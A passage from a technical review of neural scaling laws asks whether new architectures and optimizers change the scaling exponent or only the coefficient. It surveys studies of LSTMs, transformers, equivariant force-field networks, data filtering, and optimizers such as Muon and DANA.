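The idea that better architectures don't change the exponent began as an empirical finding. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into subsets whose sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude, searched for the best model for each subset, and plotted the error against the amount of data. The exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 depending on the task, but within a task, better architectures and optimizers lowered the curve without changing its exponent.

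The study provided little evidence about architecture because it covered six networks in four fields, so at most two fields had more than one network to compare. Its translation results also show how much an exponent depends on what researchers hold fixed. Two LSTM models of constant size, fitted with a floor, had data exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. When the model grew with the dataset, the exponent was only 0.128.

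Kaplan and colleagues later compared LSTMs with transformers on the same text, and the two designs seemed to differ by a constant factor. But within each passage, LSTMs predicted the first tokens about as well as transformers and fell behind on later ones, where predictions can use information from further back.

### Ten architectures on the same text

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Hestness. They trained more than 100 models, spanning ten architectures and 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on web text from C4. The slope of loss against compute differed greatly between architectures. The ordinary transformer had the best slope, although other designs beat it at particular sizes.

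One of the weaker designs replaced attention with lightweight convolutions, which combine only nearby tokens. At about 17 million parameters, its loss was 2.50, almost the same as the transformer's 2.47. At 2.3 billion parameters, its loss was 1.75, which the transformer had reached with about a seventh of the compute. The Performer, which approximates attention to reduce compute on long texts, also scaled poorly. Its loss fell by only about 3 percent from the "base" size to the "large" size, compared with about 8 percent for the transformer. By contrast, a mixture of softmaxes, which averages several output distributions, lowered the transformer's loss by 2 to 3 percent at each of three sizes, much as a change in the coefficient would.

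Tay and colleagues tested early versions of the mixture-of-experts and looped designs that Liu and Gore expect to share the transformer's exponents. One was the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. Interpolating between the transformer's published losses indicates that a transformer would have needed 1.2, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 times as much compute to match the four smaller Switch models. This advantage could keep growing, which would mean a higher exponent, or it could level off near twofold. The fifth and largest Switch model did worse than the transformer, but Tay and colleagues had scaled it in a way they considered far from optimal.

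The Universal Transformer, the looped model, performed much worse than the ordinary transformer at its smallest size but almost as well at its largest. About half of that catching up came in a single increase in size, in which estimated compute rose by only a third while training speed fell by a factor of five. Tay and colleagues list it among the designs that are difficult to scale.

These slopes are not directly comparable to the exponents in the Chinchilla formula. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps instead of looking for the best split between parameters and data, and they fitted straight lines without subtracting a loss floor. Porian and colleagues later showed that uneven tuning can strongly distort a slope, so small differences between architectures mean little. The convolutional network's result is harder to dismiss, because its loss hardly fell when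 its compute almost doubled at the top of the range.

### Re-measuring the step from LSTMs to transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on C4, tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the lowest loss reached at each compute budget. They also trained transformers with the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of earlier designs.

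The compute exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The researchers treat the difference between the two transformers as a constant factor. If the gap between their exponents is real, the modern design's advantage would grow only 1.8-fold over a millionfold scale-up. The gains from separate changes don't simply multiply, however. Their product, which includes the gain from switching from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but making all the changes together produced a 7.9-fold saving.

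The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows much faster. With exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, the compute saving almost doubles each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOPs, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the saving would reach a factor of 352, even with Kaplan's inefficient split between parameters and data.

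That extrapolation is very uncertain. The researchers estimated a total saving of a factor of 3,360 from all the innovations they considered. When they varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

The stated error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but it covers only the curve fit. A larger risk is that someone could find better settings for LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* acknowledges this, but also cites Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. This second result makes it less likely that the difference is an accident of tuning.

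The transformers became deeper as they became wider, while the LSTMs in the main comparison all had a single layer. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the largest LSTM had about 94 percent of its parameters in token embeddings and only about 1.2 million in the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had about 16 million parameters outside its embeddings. Part of the difference in exponents may therefore come from making the LSTMs wider but not deeper, although using two layers gave a higher loss and a lower exponent. The experiments also used a plain LSTM available in 2012 and excluded later variants such as xLSTM, so the result does not show how modern recurrent networks scale.

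### A lower exponent or a higher floor

The LSTM's shallower slope could also come from a higher floor. The LSTM's training gradients reached back only 32 tokens, so it had little chance to learn to use information from further away, whereas the transformers could use up to 128 tokens. As in the theory based on text statistics, a model limited to a shorter context has a higher floor.

The researchers also fitted the floor separately for each architecture and got values close to 1.9 every time. But the measured losses were far above 1.9 (the total losses at the two comparison points were 5.3 and 4.4), so they constrain the floor only loosely. If the LSTM's floor were 2.7, these losses would imply an exponent of about 0.093, the same as the transformer's. A difference of 0.8 nats between the floors would be large, and a smaller one would explain only part of the gap between the exponents.

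Kaplan's results by position in the passage fit this explanation, as does the near-halt in the convolutional network's progress. The transformer's advantage grows with scale whether the LSTM has a lower exponent or a higher loss floor, but the long-range forecasts differ. An LSTM with only a lower exponent can match any transformer given enough compute, while one with a higher floor cannot reach some losses with any amount of compute.

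### Building in symmetry

Symmetry allows a cleaner test because researchers know the structure in the data exactly. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network obeys this rule by construction, while an unconstrained network has to learn it from examples.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four networks on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms. All four networks pass messages between atoms, and three have symmetry built in, with increasingly detailed representations of geometry.

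| Network | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 (0.141 to 0.143) |
| EGNN, which uses vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 (0.169 to 0.178) |
| GemNet-OC, which uses distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 (0.252 to 0.257) |
| eSEN, which uses higher-order geometric features | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 (0.401 to 0.406) |

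Suppose the unconstrained network and eSEN performed equally at some compute budget. If the unconstrained network's compute then grew a thousandfold, eSEN would match its performance with almost 90 times less compute.

The manifold theory has difficulty explaining such a large change. If α = 4/d, the parameter exponents imply a dimension of about 14 for the unconstrained network and 5 for eSEN. Rotations have only three degrees of freedom, so removing them should lower the dimension by at most three. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make a similar point and conclude that the effect needs a new theory.

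Symmetry may also be only part of the cause. eSEN's compute exponent rose when the researchers increased the maximum order of its features from 2 to 4, which lets it represent finer angular detail, even though both versions have the symmetry built in. Training the unconstrained network to learn the symmetry did not have the same effect as building it in. When the researchers added five randomly rotated copies of each molecule to the training data, the data exponent rose slightly, the parameter exponent fell, and the compute exponent did not change.

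The fits assume that the loss has a floor of zero. A positive floor shared by all four networks would not explain the pattern, because subtracting it would raise the exponents most for the networks with the lowest losses. Tuning did not obviously favour eSEN either, since its settings came from earlier work while the other three networks had their own searches for good settings. But the largest models had to fit on a single 40-gigabyte GPU, and the researchers enlarged the models only by widening them, so the exponents may not hold at larger scales.

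A similar experiment on a different task found no change in the compute exponent. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict the motion of colliding rigid objects, with budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs. The compute exponents were statistically compatible, at 0.268 for the ordinary transformer (95 percent interval 0.213 to 0.284) and 0.236 for the equivariant one (0.212 to 0.267). The equivariant transformer's loss was about half as large at every budget. At these exponents, the ordinary transformer would need roughly 16 times as much compute to match it.

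The parameter exponent fell from 0.909 for the ordinary transformer to 0.348 for the equivariant one, while the data exponent rose from 0.379 to 0.734. These changes nearly cancelled in the compute exponent, so a forecaster who reused the old compute exponent would have predicted the improvement in loss fairly well. But the forecaster would have divided compute badly between model size and training data, because the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.29 for the ordinary transformer and C^0.68 for the equivariant one. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the equivariant transformer needs few parameters to represent free motion but many more to detect collisions precisely.

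In the particle-physics experiments by Bahl and colleagues, symmetry also changed mainly the coefficient. The choice of baseline may explain why the molecular networks behaved differently. Both of Brehmer's transformers could relate any two parts of a scene, and both had the rigidity of objects built in, so the ordinary one already had access to much of the relevant structure. The unconstrained molecular network was more limited and became less accurate when the researchers made it deeper. Training both kinds of baseline on both tasks would show whether the baseline or the task caused the difference.

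### Changing the data instead

If data determines scaling exponents, changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed should change them. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* with QualityPajama, a suite of 23 datasets made from the same web crawl by filtering pages, removing duplicates, or having a language model rewrite the text. They trained more than 2,000 transformers of a single design, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters.

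Across 12 datasets made by filtering the same crawl in different ways, the parameter exponent ranged from 0.34 to 0.43 and the data exponent from 0.18 to 0.25. Together these imply compute exponents from 0.12 to 0.15, so the choice of filter changed the compute exponent by up to a quarter. Lavie and colleagues also note that preprocessing can change an exponent, and caution against treating exponents as universal properties of the data.

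The data-driven theories did not predict which datasets would have higher exponents. Ardalani and colleagues measured how steeply token frequencies fall with rank in each dataset, and found that this steepness had a weak negative correlation (−0.37) with the parameter exponent and almost no correlation with the data exponent. This agrees with Hutter's result that single words cannot explain the exponent, and it does not refute the quantization model.

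The fits are a weak point. Across 299 combinations of training and test data, 59 percent of the fits gave a loss floor below 0.1 nats, which is implausible for natural text. Exponents and coefficients also tended to rise and fall together, as they do when many combinations of constants fit the same curve. Every training step used about a million tokens, so the shortest runs lasted only about 100 steps. The qualitative trends remained when the researchers penalized implausible floors, which suggests that the data had a real effect even if its size is uncertain.

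The fits with more plausible floors mostly gave higher data exponents. For unfiltered web text and three datasets that contained rewritten text, the floors were between 1.4 and 1.5 and the data exponents between 0.29 and 0.34, close to Liu and Gore's one third. One filtered dataset had a floor of 1.35 and a data exponent of only 0.18, so the floor does not explain all the variation. These results are consistent with an exponent that is nearly the same for many kinds of text, but they do not establish one.

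### What loss-to-loss relations can show

Some researchers plot a model's loss on one test set against its loss on another, instead of against compute. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) found that this relation depends far more on the training data than on the architecture, even when the comparison includes Mamba, a state-space model. The relation doesn't measure how quickly a model improves, so it supports data-driven explanations of exponents less than it seems to.

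Suppose the reducible loss falls as A₁/C^γ₁ on the first test and A₂/C^γ₂ on the second. Eliminating C gives

reducible loss on test 2 = constant × (reducible loss on test 1)^(γ₂/γ₁)

The curve depends on the ratio of the exponents, not their absolute values. For example, if γ₁ is 0.10 and γ₂ is 0.12, the ratio is 1.2. An architecture that behaved like the old one with C² in place of C would double both exponents, to 0.20 and 0.24. The ratio and the constant would stay the same, so the new models would lie on the same curve but move along it faster as C grows.

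A shared curve shows that architectures with equal losses on one kind of text also have nearly equal losses on another. A departure from it could therefore reveal an architecture that improved only on certain data, such as books with long-range dependencies. The shared curve is evidence that data determine how progress on one test relates to progress on another, but a new architecture could still raise every exponent.

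### Which changes moved the exponent

One hypothesis is that an exponent changes when an architecture gains or loses access to structure in the data. The table compares the cases where researchers measured a compute exponent.

| Change | Access gained | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Older to modern transformer | Little or none | 0.089 to 0.093 |
| LSTM to transformer | Longer context | 0.067 to 0.093 |
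| Unconstrained network to eSEN, on molecules | Rotational symmetry and angular detail | 0.142 to 0.403 |
| Training the unconstrained network on rotated molecules | Rotational symmetry, learned from examples | No change from about 0.14 |
| Ordinary to equivariant transformer, on rigid objects | Symmetry | 0.268 to 0.236, with overlapping intervals |

The first three rows fit the hypothesis, as do the results for convolutional networks on hierarchical toy data, where reusing the same filters at every position doubled the data exponent. The last two rows contradict the simplest form of the hypothesis, since both changes gave the network access to a symmetry without raising its compute exponent.

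A narrower version would fit all five. If a network can learn the missing structure once and reuse it everywhere, lacking it at the start may raise the loss by only a constant factor. The exponent would change when the network has to make up for the missing structure again at each finer level of detail. For example, further training would make more distant tokens informative, so an LSTM with a short memory misses more and more of the useful context. This version is speculative, because such an explanation is easy to construct once the results are known. A direct test would be to train one architecture on the same text with several context limits, for long enough to measure the loss floor and the exponent separately.

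The evidence is too narrow to establish whether architecture changes the exponent for language models. The clearest change on text comes from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a higher loss floor could explain part of it. For mixture-of-experts models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes a constant twofold efficiency gain from earlier literature instead of measuring one, and notes that the gain might grow if the number of experts increases with scale. The evidence for looped models comes mainly from four sizes of the Universal Transformer, and loss-to-loss relations cannot supply an exponent for state-space models. A forecaster can reasonably treat a new activation function or normalization method as a constant factor. For an architecture that changes what information a model can use, these experiments justify neither keeping the old exponent nor assuming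 a particular new one.

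## What happens to exponents when the optimizer changes

A new optimizer changes how quickly training reaches a good solution, without changing what the network can represent or what information it receives. It can also speed up learning in some directions more than in others. In simple models, these changes in speed are enough to raise some scaling exponents considerably. In language models, the gains from new optimizers look mostly like changes in a coefficient, and any change in the compute exponent appears to be about 5 percent or less.

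### How an optimizer can alter an exponent

In a model with fixed features, each step of gradient descent removes a fraction ηλ of the remaining error in a mode, where η is the learning rate and λ is the mode's eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue limits η, because too large a step would overshoot in its mode. If the eigenvalues fall with rank as i^(−2), the hundredth mode takes about 10,000 times as many steps to learn as the first.

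A preconditioned optimizer rescales the gradient to reduce this imbalance. The natural gradient multiplies it by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, so every mode improves at the same rate. Multiplying by the inverse square root of the matrix is a milder correction, and the hundredth mode then takes about 100 times as many steps as the first. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−b) and the target's power as i^(−(1+a)), the milder correction doubles the step exponent from a/b to 2a/b.

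Neither correction changes how many modes N features can express or how many can be learned from D examples. In such a model, the parameter and data exponents should therefore stay the same if training runs to completion.

AdamW, the optimizer used to train most language models, rescales each parameter's gradient separately. Newer optimizers treat the weights of a layer as a matrix. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices that estimate how strong each direction is. SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates that Shampoo finds. Muon replaces each update with a nearby matrix whose singular values are all equal, so weak directions move as far as strong ones.

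### A large effect with fixed features

In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured the parameter exponent for five optimizers in the random-feature model, where the features stay fixed. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions, and the variance of dimension i fell as i^(−(1+s)). They tried six values of s and took s = 1 as typical of language. They fitted each exponent using student models with 200 to 5,000 features.

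| Optimizer | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Rescaling of each parameter (stand-in for AdamW) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Inverse square root (stand-in for Muon) | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Natural gradient | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

At s = 1, the natural gradient's exponent was 2.6 times that of gradient descent. If this carried over to language models, forecasts based on older optimizers would badly underestimate the returns to scale.

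However, Ramani and Jain stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps, while they calculated the natural-gradient solution exactly. Both methods minimize the same squared error over the same features, so gradient descent would eventually reach essentially the same solution. At s = 1 and 5,000 features, its loss was still about 86 percent higher than the exact solution's. Ramani and Jain acknowledge that part of natural gradient's measured advantage comes from the limited number of training steps.

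Unfinished training appears to account for nearly all of the exponent gap. A gap of 0.196 means that gradient descent's relative loss grows by a factor of 25^0.196, or 1.88, as the number of features increases from 200 to 5,000. Unfinished training produced almost the same factor, 1.86, at the largest size.

The number of modes learned also explains why the gap depends on the spectrum. With Ramani and Jain's learning rate, and if the features have roughly the same spectrum as the inputs, 2,000 steps of gradient descent learn about 600 modes at s = 0.25, 55 at s = 1 and 14 at s = 2. A student that has learned only 14 modes can't use most of its thousands of features, so its exponent is close to zero. The stand-in for Muon also took 2,000 steps, which would learn about 3,000 modes at s = 1. It had therefore nearly finished training, and its exponent matched the natural gradient's.

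The experiment made models larger without training them for longer. A power law also fit the gradient descent losses poorly. At s = 1, it explained 81 percent of their variation, compared with more than 99 percent for the natural gradient. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect transfers to large language models.

### A softmax layer with the same exponent for every optimizer

Lee, Basil, Liu and Gore, two of whom proposed the one-third law, reached a different conclusion in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*. They trained a single softmax layer, using fresh examples at every step, to imitate a teacher that assigns each input to one of 128 classes. The layer could always lower its loss by enlarging its weights, which made its predictions more confident.

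The loss can be split into two parts. The radial part is the loss the student would have if its weights pointed in exactly the teacher's direction but kept their current overall size. It falls as the weights grow. The tangential part is the rest, which comes from the student's weights pointing slightly away from the teacher's direction. Random variation between batches keeps pushing them out of alignment.

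| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Radial exponent per step, α_r | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Tangential exponent per step, α_t | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2α_r + α_t | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Power of D with which the best learning rate changes | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Data exponent after tuning | 0.341 | 0.341 |

Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the radial and tangential parts of the loss fall at nearly the same rate, so the total loss follows a single power law. Under Adam, the radial part falls faster and the tangential part much more slowly. The total loss therefore drops quickly at first and then levels off, and an exponent fitted to one Adam run depends on which stretch of the run is used for the fit.

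Lee and colleagues explain the relation 2α_r + α_t = 1 by assuming that the optimizer rescales its updates by a factor proportional to the size of the weights raised to the power q. They derive α_r = 1/(3 − q) and α_t = (1 − q)/(3 − q), so the relation holds for any q. For SGD, q is zero and both exponents are one third.

The tuned data exponent then follows from how the learning rate, η, affects the two parts. Leaving out constants, and at a fixed batch size:

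1. A higher learning rate makes the weights grow faster, so the radial part falls as (ηD)^(−α_r).
2. It also adds more noise to their direction, so the tangential part behaves as η^(2α_r) × D^(−α_t).
3. At the best learning rate, the two parts have a fixed ratio. Setting them proportional to each other gives η ∝ D^((α_t − α_r)/(3α_r)).
4. With that learning rate, the total loss falls as D^(−(2α_r + α_t)/3). This is D^(−1/3) whenever 2α_r + α_t = 1.

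For Adam, step 3 predicts that the best learning rate falls as D^(−0.28), close to the measured D^(−0.25).

All seven optimizers in the study, including Muon, sign descent and three versions between SGD and Adam, followed the relation to within a few percent. Six had tuned data exponents within 2.5 percent of one third, and sign descent reached one third only when the researchers tuned its batch size too. Schedules that lowered the learning rate during training cut the loss by 30 to 60 percent but kept the exponent within 0.03 of one third, as long as the peak learning rate stayed within 2.5 times the best constant rate.

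The result is clear for this model, which is much simpler than a transformer. It has one layer, no weight decay and no randomness in its labels. The exponent can also change with the data. Lee and colleagues predict that it will be above one third if fewer examples lie near the boundaries between classes, but still the same for every optimizer.

### Exponents per step and per sample

The per-step exponent measures how fast the loss falls during one run with fixed settings. The per-sample exponent measures how fast the loss of the best run at each amount of data falls as the data grows. The two can differ even if every step uses the same number of fresh examples, because the best learning rate and batch size may change with the amount of data. Adam's radial and tangential exponents are per step, while its exponent of 0.341 is per sample.

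This distinction removes part of the conflict between the two studies. Ramani and Jain reused the same training examples at every step, so preconditioning let a model learn more from a fixed dataset in 2,000 steps. Lee and colleagues measured how much the loss improves with more data after tuning. An optimizer can do much better on the first measure without changing the exponent on the second. The studies also varied different resources. Lee and colleagues' student models were all the same size, while Ramani and Jain's differed mainly in number of features.

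The relevant exponent for a forecast depends on what limits training. A higher exponent per step is valuable if compute is scarce and data can be reused, but the exponent per sample matters more if each example appears only once.

### Exponents that provably depend on the optimizer

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, proved that the optimizer can change how the number of training steps needed grows with vocabulary size. Their model predicts the next token from the current one alone. Its eigenvalues are the token frequencies, so gradient descent is slow to learn what follows rare tokens.

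When token frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of gradient descent steps needed to cut the reducible loss to a fraction ε of its starting value grows as d^(1−ε), where d is the vocabulary size. For sign descent, which Kunstner and Bach use as a stand-in for Adam, the number grows as d^(1/2). Doubling the vocabulary therefore multiplies the steps needed to remove 90 percent of the reducible loss by 1.87 with gradient descent and by 1.41 with sign descent. Tests on web text with vocabularies of up to 32,000 tokens followed these predictions closely.

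The optimizer also changes the shape of the loss curve. Under gradient descent, the loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, which is not a power law. Under sign descent with a learning rate tuned to the length of the run, the loss eventually falls as the inverse square of the number of steps.

The advantage depends on the data. If token frequencies fall faster than Zipf's law, such as k^(−2), the number of steps gradient descent needs no longer depends on the vocabulary size d, while the number sign descent needs still grows as d^(1/2). Kunstner and Bach processed the whole dataset at every step, so these results apply to the number of steps, not samples. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) gives a similar result for Muon in a model that memorizes associations with power-law frequencies. Muon's excess loss falls at least as fast as T^(−2), up to logarithmic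 factors, where T is the number of steps. If the frequencies fall as k^(−2), gradient descent's excess loss falls no faster than about T^(−0.5).

Accelerated methods can also raise the exponent per sample. They use momentum, which updates the weights with a running average of past gradients. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) analyses these methods in a random-feature model trained on each example only once. It proves that ordinary momentum, which averages over a fixed number of recent steps, has the same exponents as SGD. The paper's method, DANA, averages over a period that grows with training and gradually reduces the weight given to momentum, which would otherwise accumulate too much noise.

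For b above 1, t steps of DANA at its best setting lower the loss as much as about t^(2−1/b) steps of SGD. With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the loss exponent rises from 0.33 under SGD to 0.44 under DANA while the unlearned modes dominate the loss. Each step uses a fixed number of new examples, so the exponent is the same whether measured against steps or samples.

The data still limit the exponent. Kernel regression on the same examples, trained to completion, has an exponent of a, which is 0.5 in this case. DANA's exponent is a(2b − 1)/b², which cannot exceed a because (b − 1)² is never negative. SGD's exponent is below this limit, and DANA makes up part of the difference. This is the weakest form of recipe-independence, in which the data determine only the maximum exponent.

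Ferbach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs on web text. The momentum weight in DANA falls as a power of time, and powers between 0.6 and 0.9 gave higher compute exponents than SGD. Training diverged at lower powers, and at a power of 1 the exponent matched SGD's. The LSTM experiments did not compare DANA with Adam, the more relevant baseline for language models. Paquette and colleagues argue that such methods could apply throughout a deep network, since random layers preserve the power-law spectrum that the methods depend on.

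Noise can cancel the gain from a larger per-step exponent. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, studied sign descent with a new random example at each step. If a term in SGD's loss falls with exponent x in the number of steps, the corresponding exponent for sign descent is 2x/(2 − x), so 0.33 becomes 0.40. The exponent is larger because sign descent's steps do not shrink as the loss falls, but for the same reason its noise does not fade unless the learning rate is lowered. After tuning, sign descent has a higher compute exponent than SGD only in some cases where SGD's own noise was the main obstacle.

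These proofs do not contradict the one-third result, because they concern squared error in linear models, whereas Lee and colleagues studied a softmax that has to become increasingly confident. None of the seven optimizers Lee's team tested lengthens its momentum during training, as DANA does. Testing DANA on the softmax layer would show whether the shared exponent holds for accelerated methods.

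### Gains measured in language models

Studies of language models usually report a new optimizer's compute gain, which is the compute AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new optimizer needs. If the researchers tuned both optimizers equally well at every size, a gain that stays constant as models grow means a better coefficient, a growing gain means a higher exponent, and a shrinking gain means a lower exponent.

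The early evidence for Muon was inconsistent. According to Ramani and Jain, *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) found that Muon matched AdamW with 52 percent of the compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.9 times. The gain was steady between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests a change in the scaling law's coefficient. But Ramani and Jain also report that Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the gain shrank from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

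Taken literally, Wen's result means that Muon has a slightly lower exponent than AdamW. If training data grow in proportion to model size, compute increases about 144-fold over that range, and Muon's shrinking gain corresponds to a compute exponent about 5 percent lower than AdamW's, such as 0.143 instead of 0.15. If the trend continued, AdamW would overtake Muon at around 3 billion parameters.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that poor tuning of the larger models had caused the decline. Researchers can search for good settings on a small model but usually have to extrapolate them to large ones. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for adjusting each optimizer's learning rate to the width and depth of the network, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width.

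With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all had a steady gain of about 1.4 between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers kept the small model's settings instead, the gain quickly disappeared. Scaling both of Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW still left a gain below 1.1 at the largest size. Poor tuning can therefore produce the pattern that Wen and colleagues found, although this does not prove it caused their result.

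These gains reflect small differences in loss. With a compute exponent of 0.05 for the total loss, a gain of 1.4 lowers the loss by less than 2 percent, so a small tuning error at one size can look like a change in the exponent.

Still, a steady gain of 1.4 limits how much Muon can have changed the exponent. Compute grew about 54-fold across Qiu's models if data grew in proportion to model size. Over that range, raising a compute exponent from 0.15 to 0.16 would have increased the gain from 1.4 to about 1.8. Raising it by the same proportion as in Ramani and Jain's comparison of the stand-ins for AdamW and Muon would have increased the gain more than sixfold.

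### Separate or shared exponents

*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate scaling law to each of five optimizers, using more than 250 runs and models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The data exponent was 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon, which, taken at face value, would mean that Muon scales much worse.

But the fitted loss floors were also different, at 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon. The irreducible loss depends on the text and not on the optimizer, so at least one of these fits must be wrong. The floor and the exponent trade off against each other, as in the Chinchilla fits, and removing a single run shifted the constants considerably.

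Volkova and colleagues used AdamW's exponents and loss floor for every optimizer and fitted only two factors for each, one multiplying the effective number of parameters and the other the effective amount of data. For Muon, the data factor was 2.08 on one family of models and 1.41 on another. For SOAP, it was 2.57 and 1.75. The parameter factors were all between 0.95 and 1.02, so changing the optimizer had almost entirely the same effect as adding data.

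When the researchers fitted both kinds of law to models below a billion parameters, sharing the exponents more than halved the error in predicting the losses of 1.5-billion-parameter models. This supports using shared exponents in a forecast, but it does not show that the exponents are equal. Across the runs used for fitting, the shared law's errors were about 3 to 27 times as large as the separate laws' errors. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each size but reused the smallest model's other settings, including weight decay, which Qiu and colleagues found has to change with width.

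In the simplified model they analysed, accelerated gradient descent has a higher step exponent than ordinary gradient descent, so their own theory does not predict equal exponents either. They reconcile this with the shared exponents by assuming that a further transformation connects the simplified model's loss to a language model's.

### An optimizer whose gain grows

A more recent optimizer, ADANA, provides some evidence for a higher exponent. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) built it by combining DANA's lengthening momentum with AdamW's rescaling. They compared it with AdamW and Muon on transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. ADANA's compute gain over AdamW grew with scale, reaching about 1.4, while Muon's shrank.

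Whether ADANA's gain over AdamW increased or decreased with model size depended on one setting, which controls how quickly the weight given to momentum grows. The gain decreased at a value of 0.75 and increased at 0.85. The same optimizer could therefore appear to have a lower or higher exponent than AdamW, depending on this setting.

Any increase in the exponent must also be small. Compute grew about 3,300-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Even if ADANA had no advantage at the smallest size, a 1.4-fold gain at the largest would imply a compute exponent about 4 percent higher. If that difference persisted, another millionfold increase in compute would raise the gain from 1.4-fold to about 2.5-fold.

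| Study | Model sizes | Compute gain over AdamW | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* | 400 million to 1.5 billion | Muon: steady, about 1.9 | Coefficient |
| Wen and colleagues | 100 million to 1.2 billion | Muon: falls from 1.4 to 1.1 | Exponent about 5 percent lower, or poorer tuning of large models |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | Muon, SOAP and Shampoo: steady, about 1.4 | Coefficient |
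| Ferbach and colleagues (2026) | 45 million to 2.6 billion | ADANA: grows to about 1.4 | Exponent at most about 4 percent higher |

These differences are too small to detect by comparing separately fitted exponents, since the compute exponents from two fits to the same Chinchilla runs differ by 20 percent. Measuring gains at matched losses is more sensitive, but it requires good settings at every size. Muon's gain shrank in Ferbach's experiments and stayed steady in Qiu's, even though both teams adjusted its learning rate to model size, so tuning remains an unresolved source of disagreement. Ramani and Jain suggest that a gain could also shrink because larger networks may learn features that even out the spectrum on their own, leaving less for a preconditioner to correct.

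### Effects on the exponent for model size

The theories of DANA and sign descent both leave the model-size term unchanged, because that term describes the error that remains after unlimited training. But in a deep network, the optimizer also influences which features the network learns, and some optimizers may make better use of extra parameters.

*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured how the rank of a transformer's feed-forward layers, roughly the number of independent directions they use, grows with their width. Across the learning rates tested, the rank in the low-frequency part of the data grew as a power of width, with an exponent of at most 0.44 for AdamW and at least 0.80 for Muon. Doubling the width would therefore increase this rank by at most 36 percent with AdamW and at least 74 percent with Muon.

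If rare skills depend on those additional directions, Muon could have a higher parameter exponent. In Zou and colleagues' version of the quantization model, the number of learned patterns would then grow faster with model size. But the extra directions may contribute little to prediction, so higher rank may not mean lower loss. Volkova's parameter factors are near 1, which suggests that Muon does not make models behave as if they were larger. However, the fit assumes equal exponents, so it cannot reveal a difference between them.

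## The argument that forecasts survive new recipes, premise by premise

Some researchers hold a strong version of the data-driven view, in which scaling laws are mainly a property of datasets and any sufficiently expressive architecture will follow them, but they add several qualifications. The data determine the general shape of the law, but its fitted constants also depend on the model. Mixture-of-experts models can scale better than ordinary transformers, and LSTMs scale worse. A network that cannot represent the core structure of the data may improve more slowly than a power law. Lower loss usually improves performance on practical tasks, but how much is hard to predict.

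With these qualifications, the view does not justify reusing an old exponent, because the exponent could be one of the constants that depend on the model. A forecaster who wants to keep it for an unfamiliar recipe needs a stricter argument, with four premises:

1. A property of the data fixes the exponent.
2. Researchers can define that property without reference to a learner.
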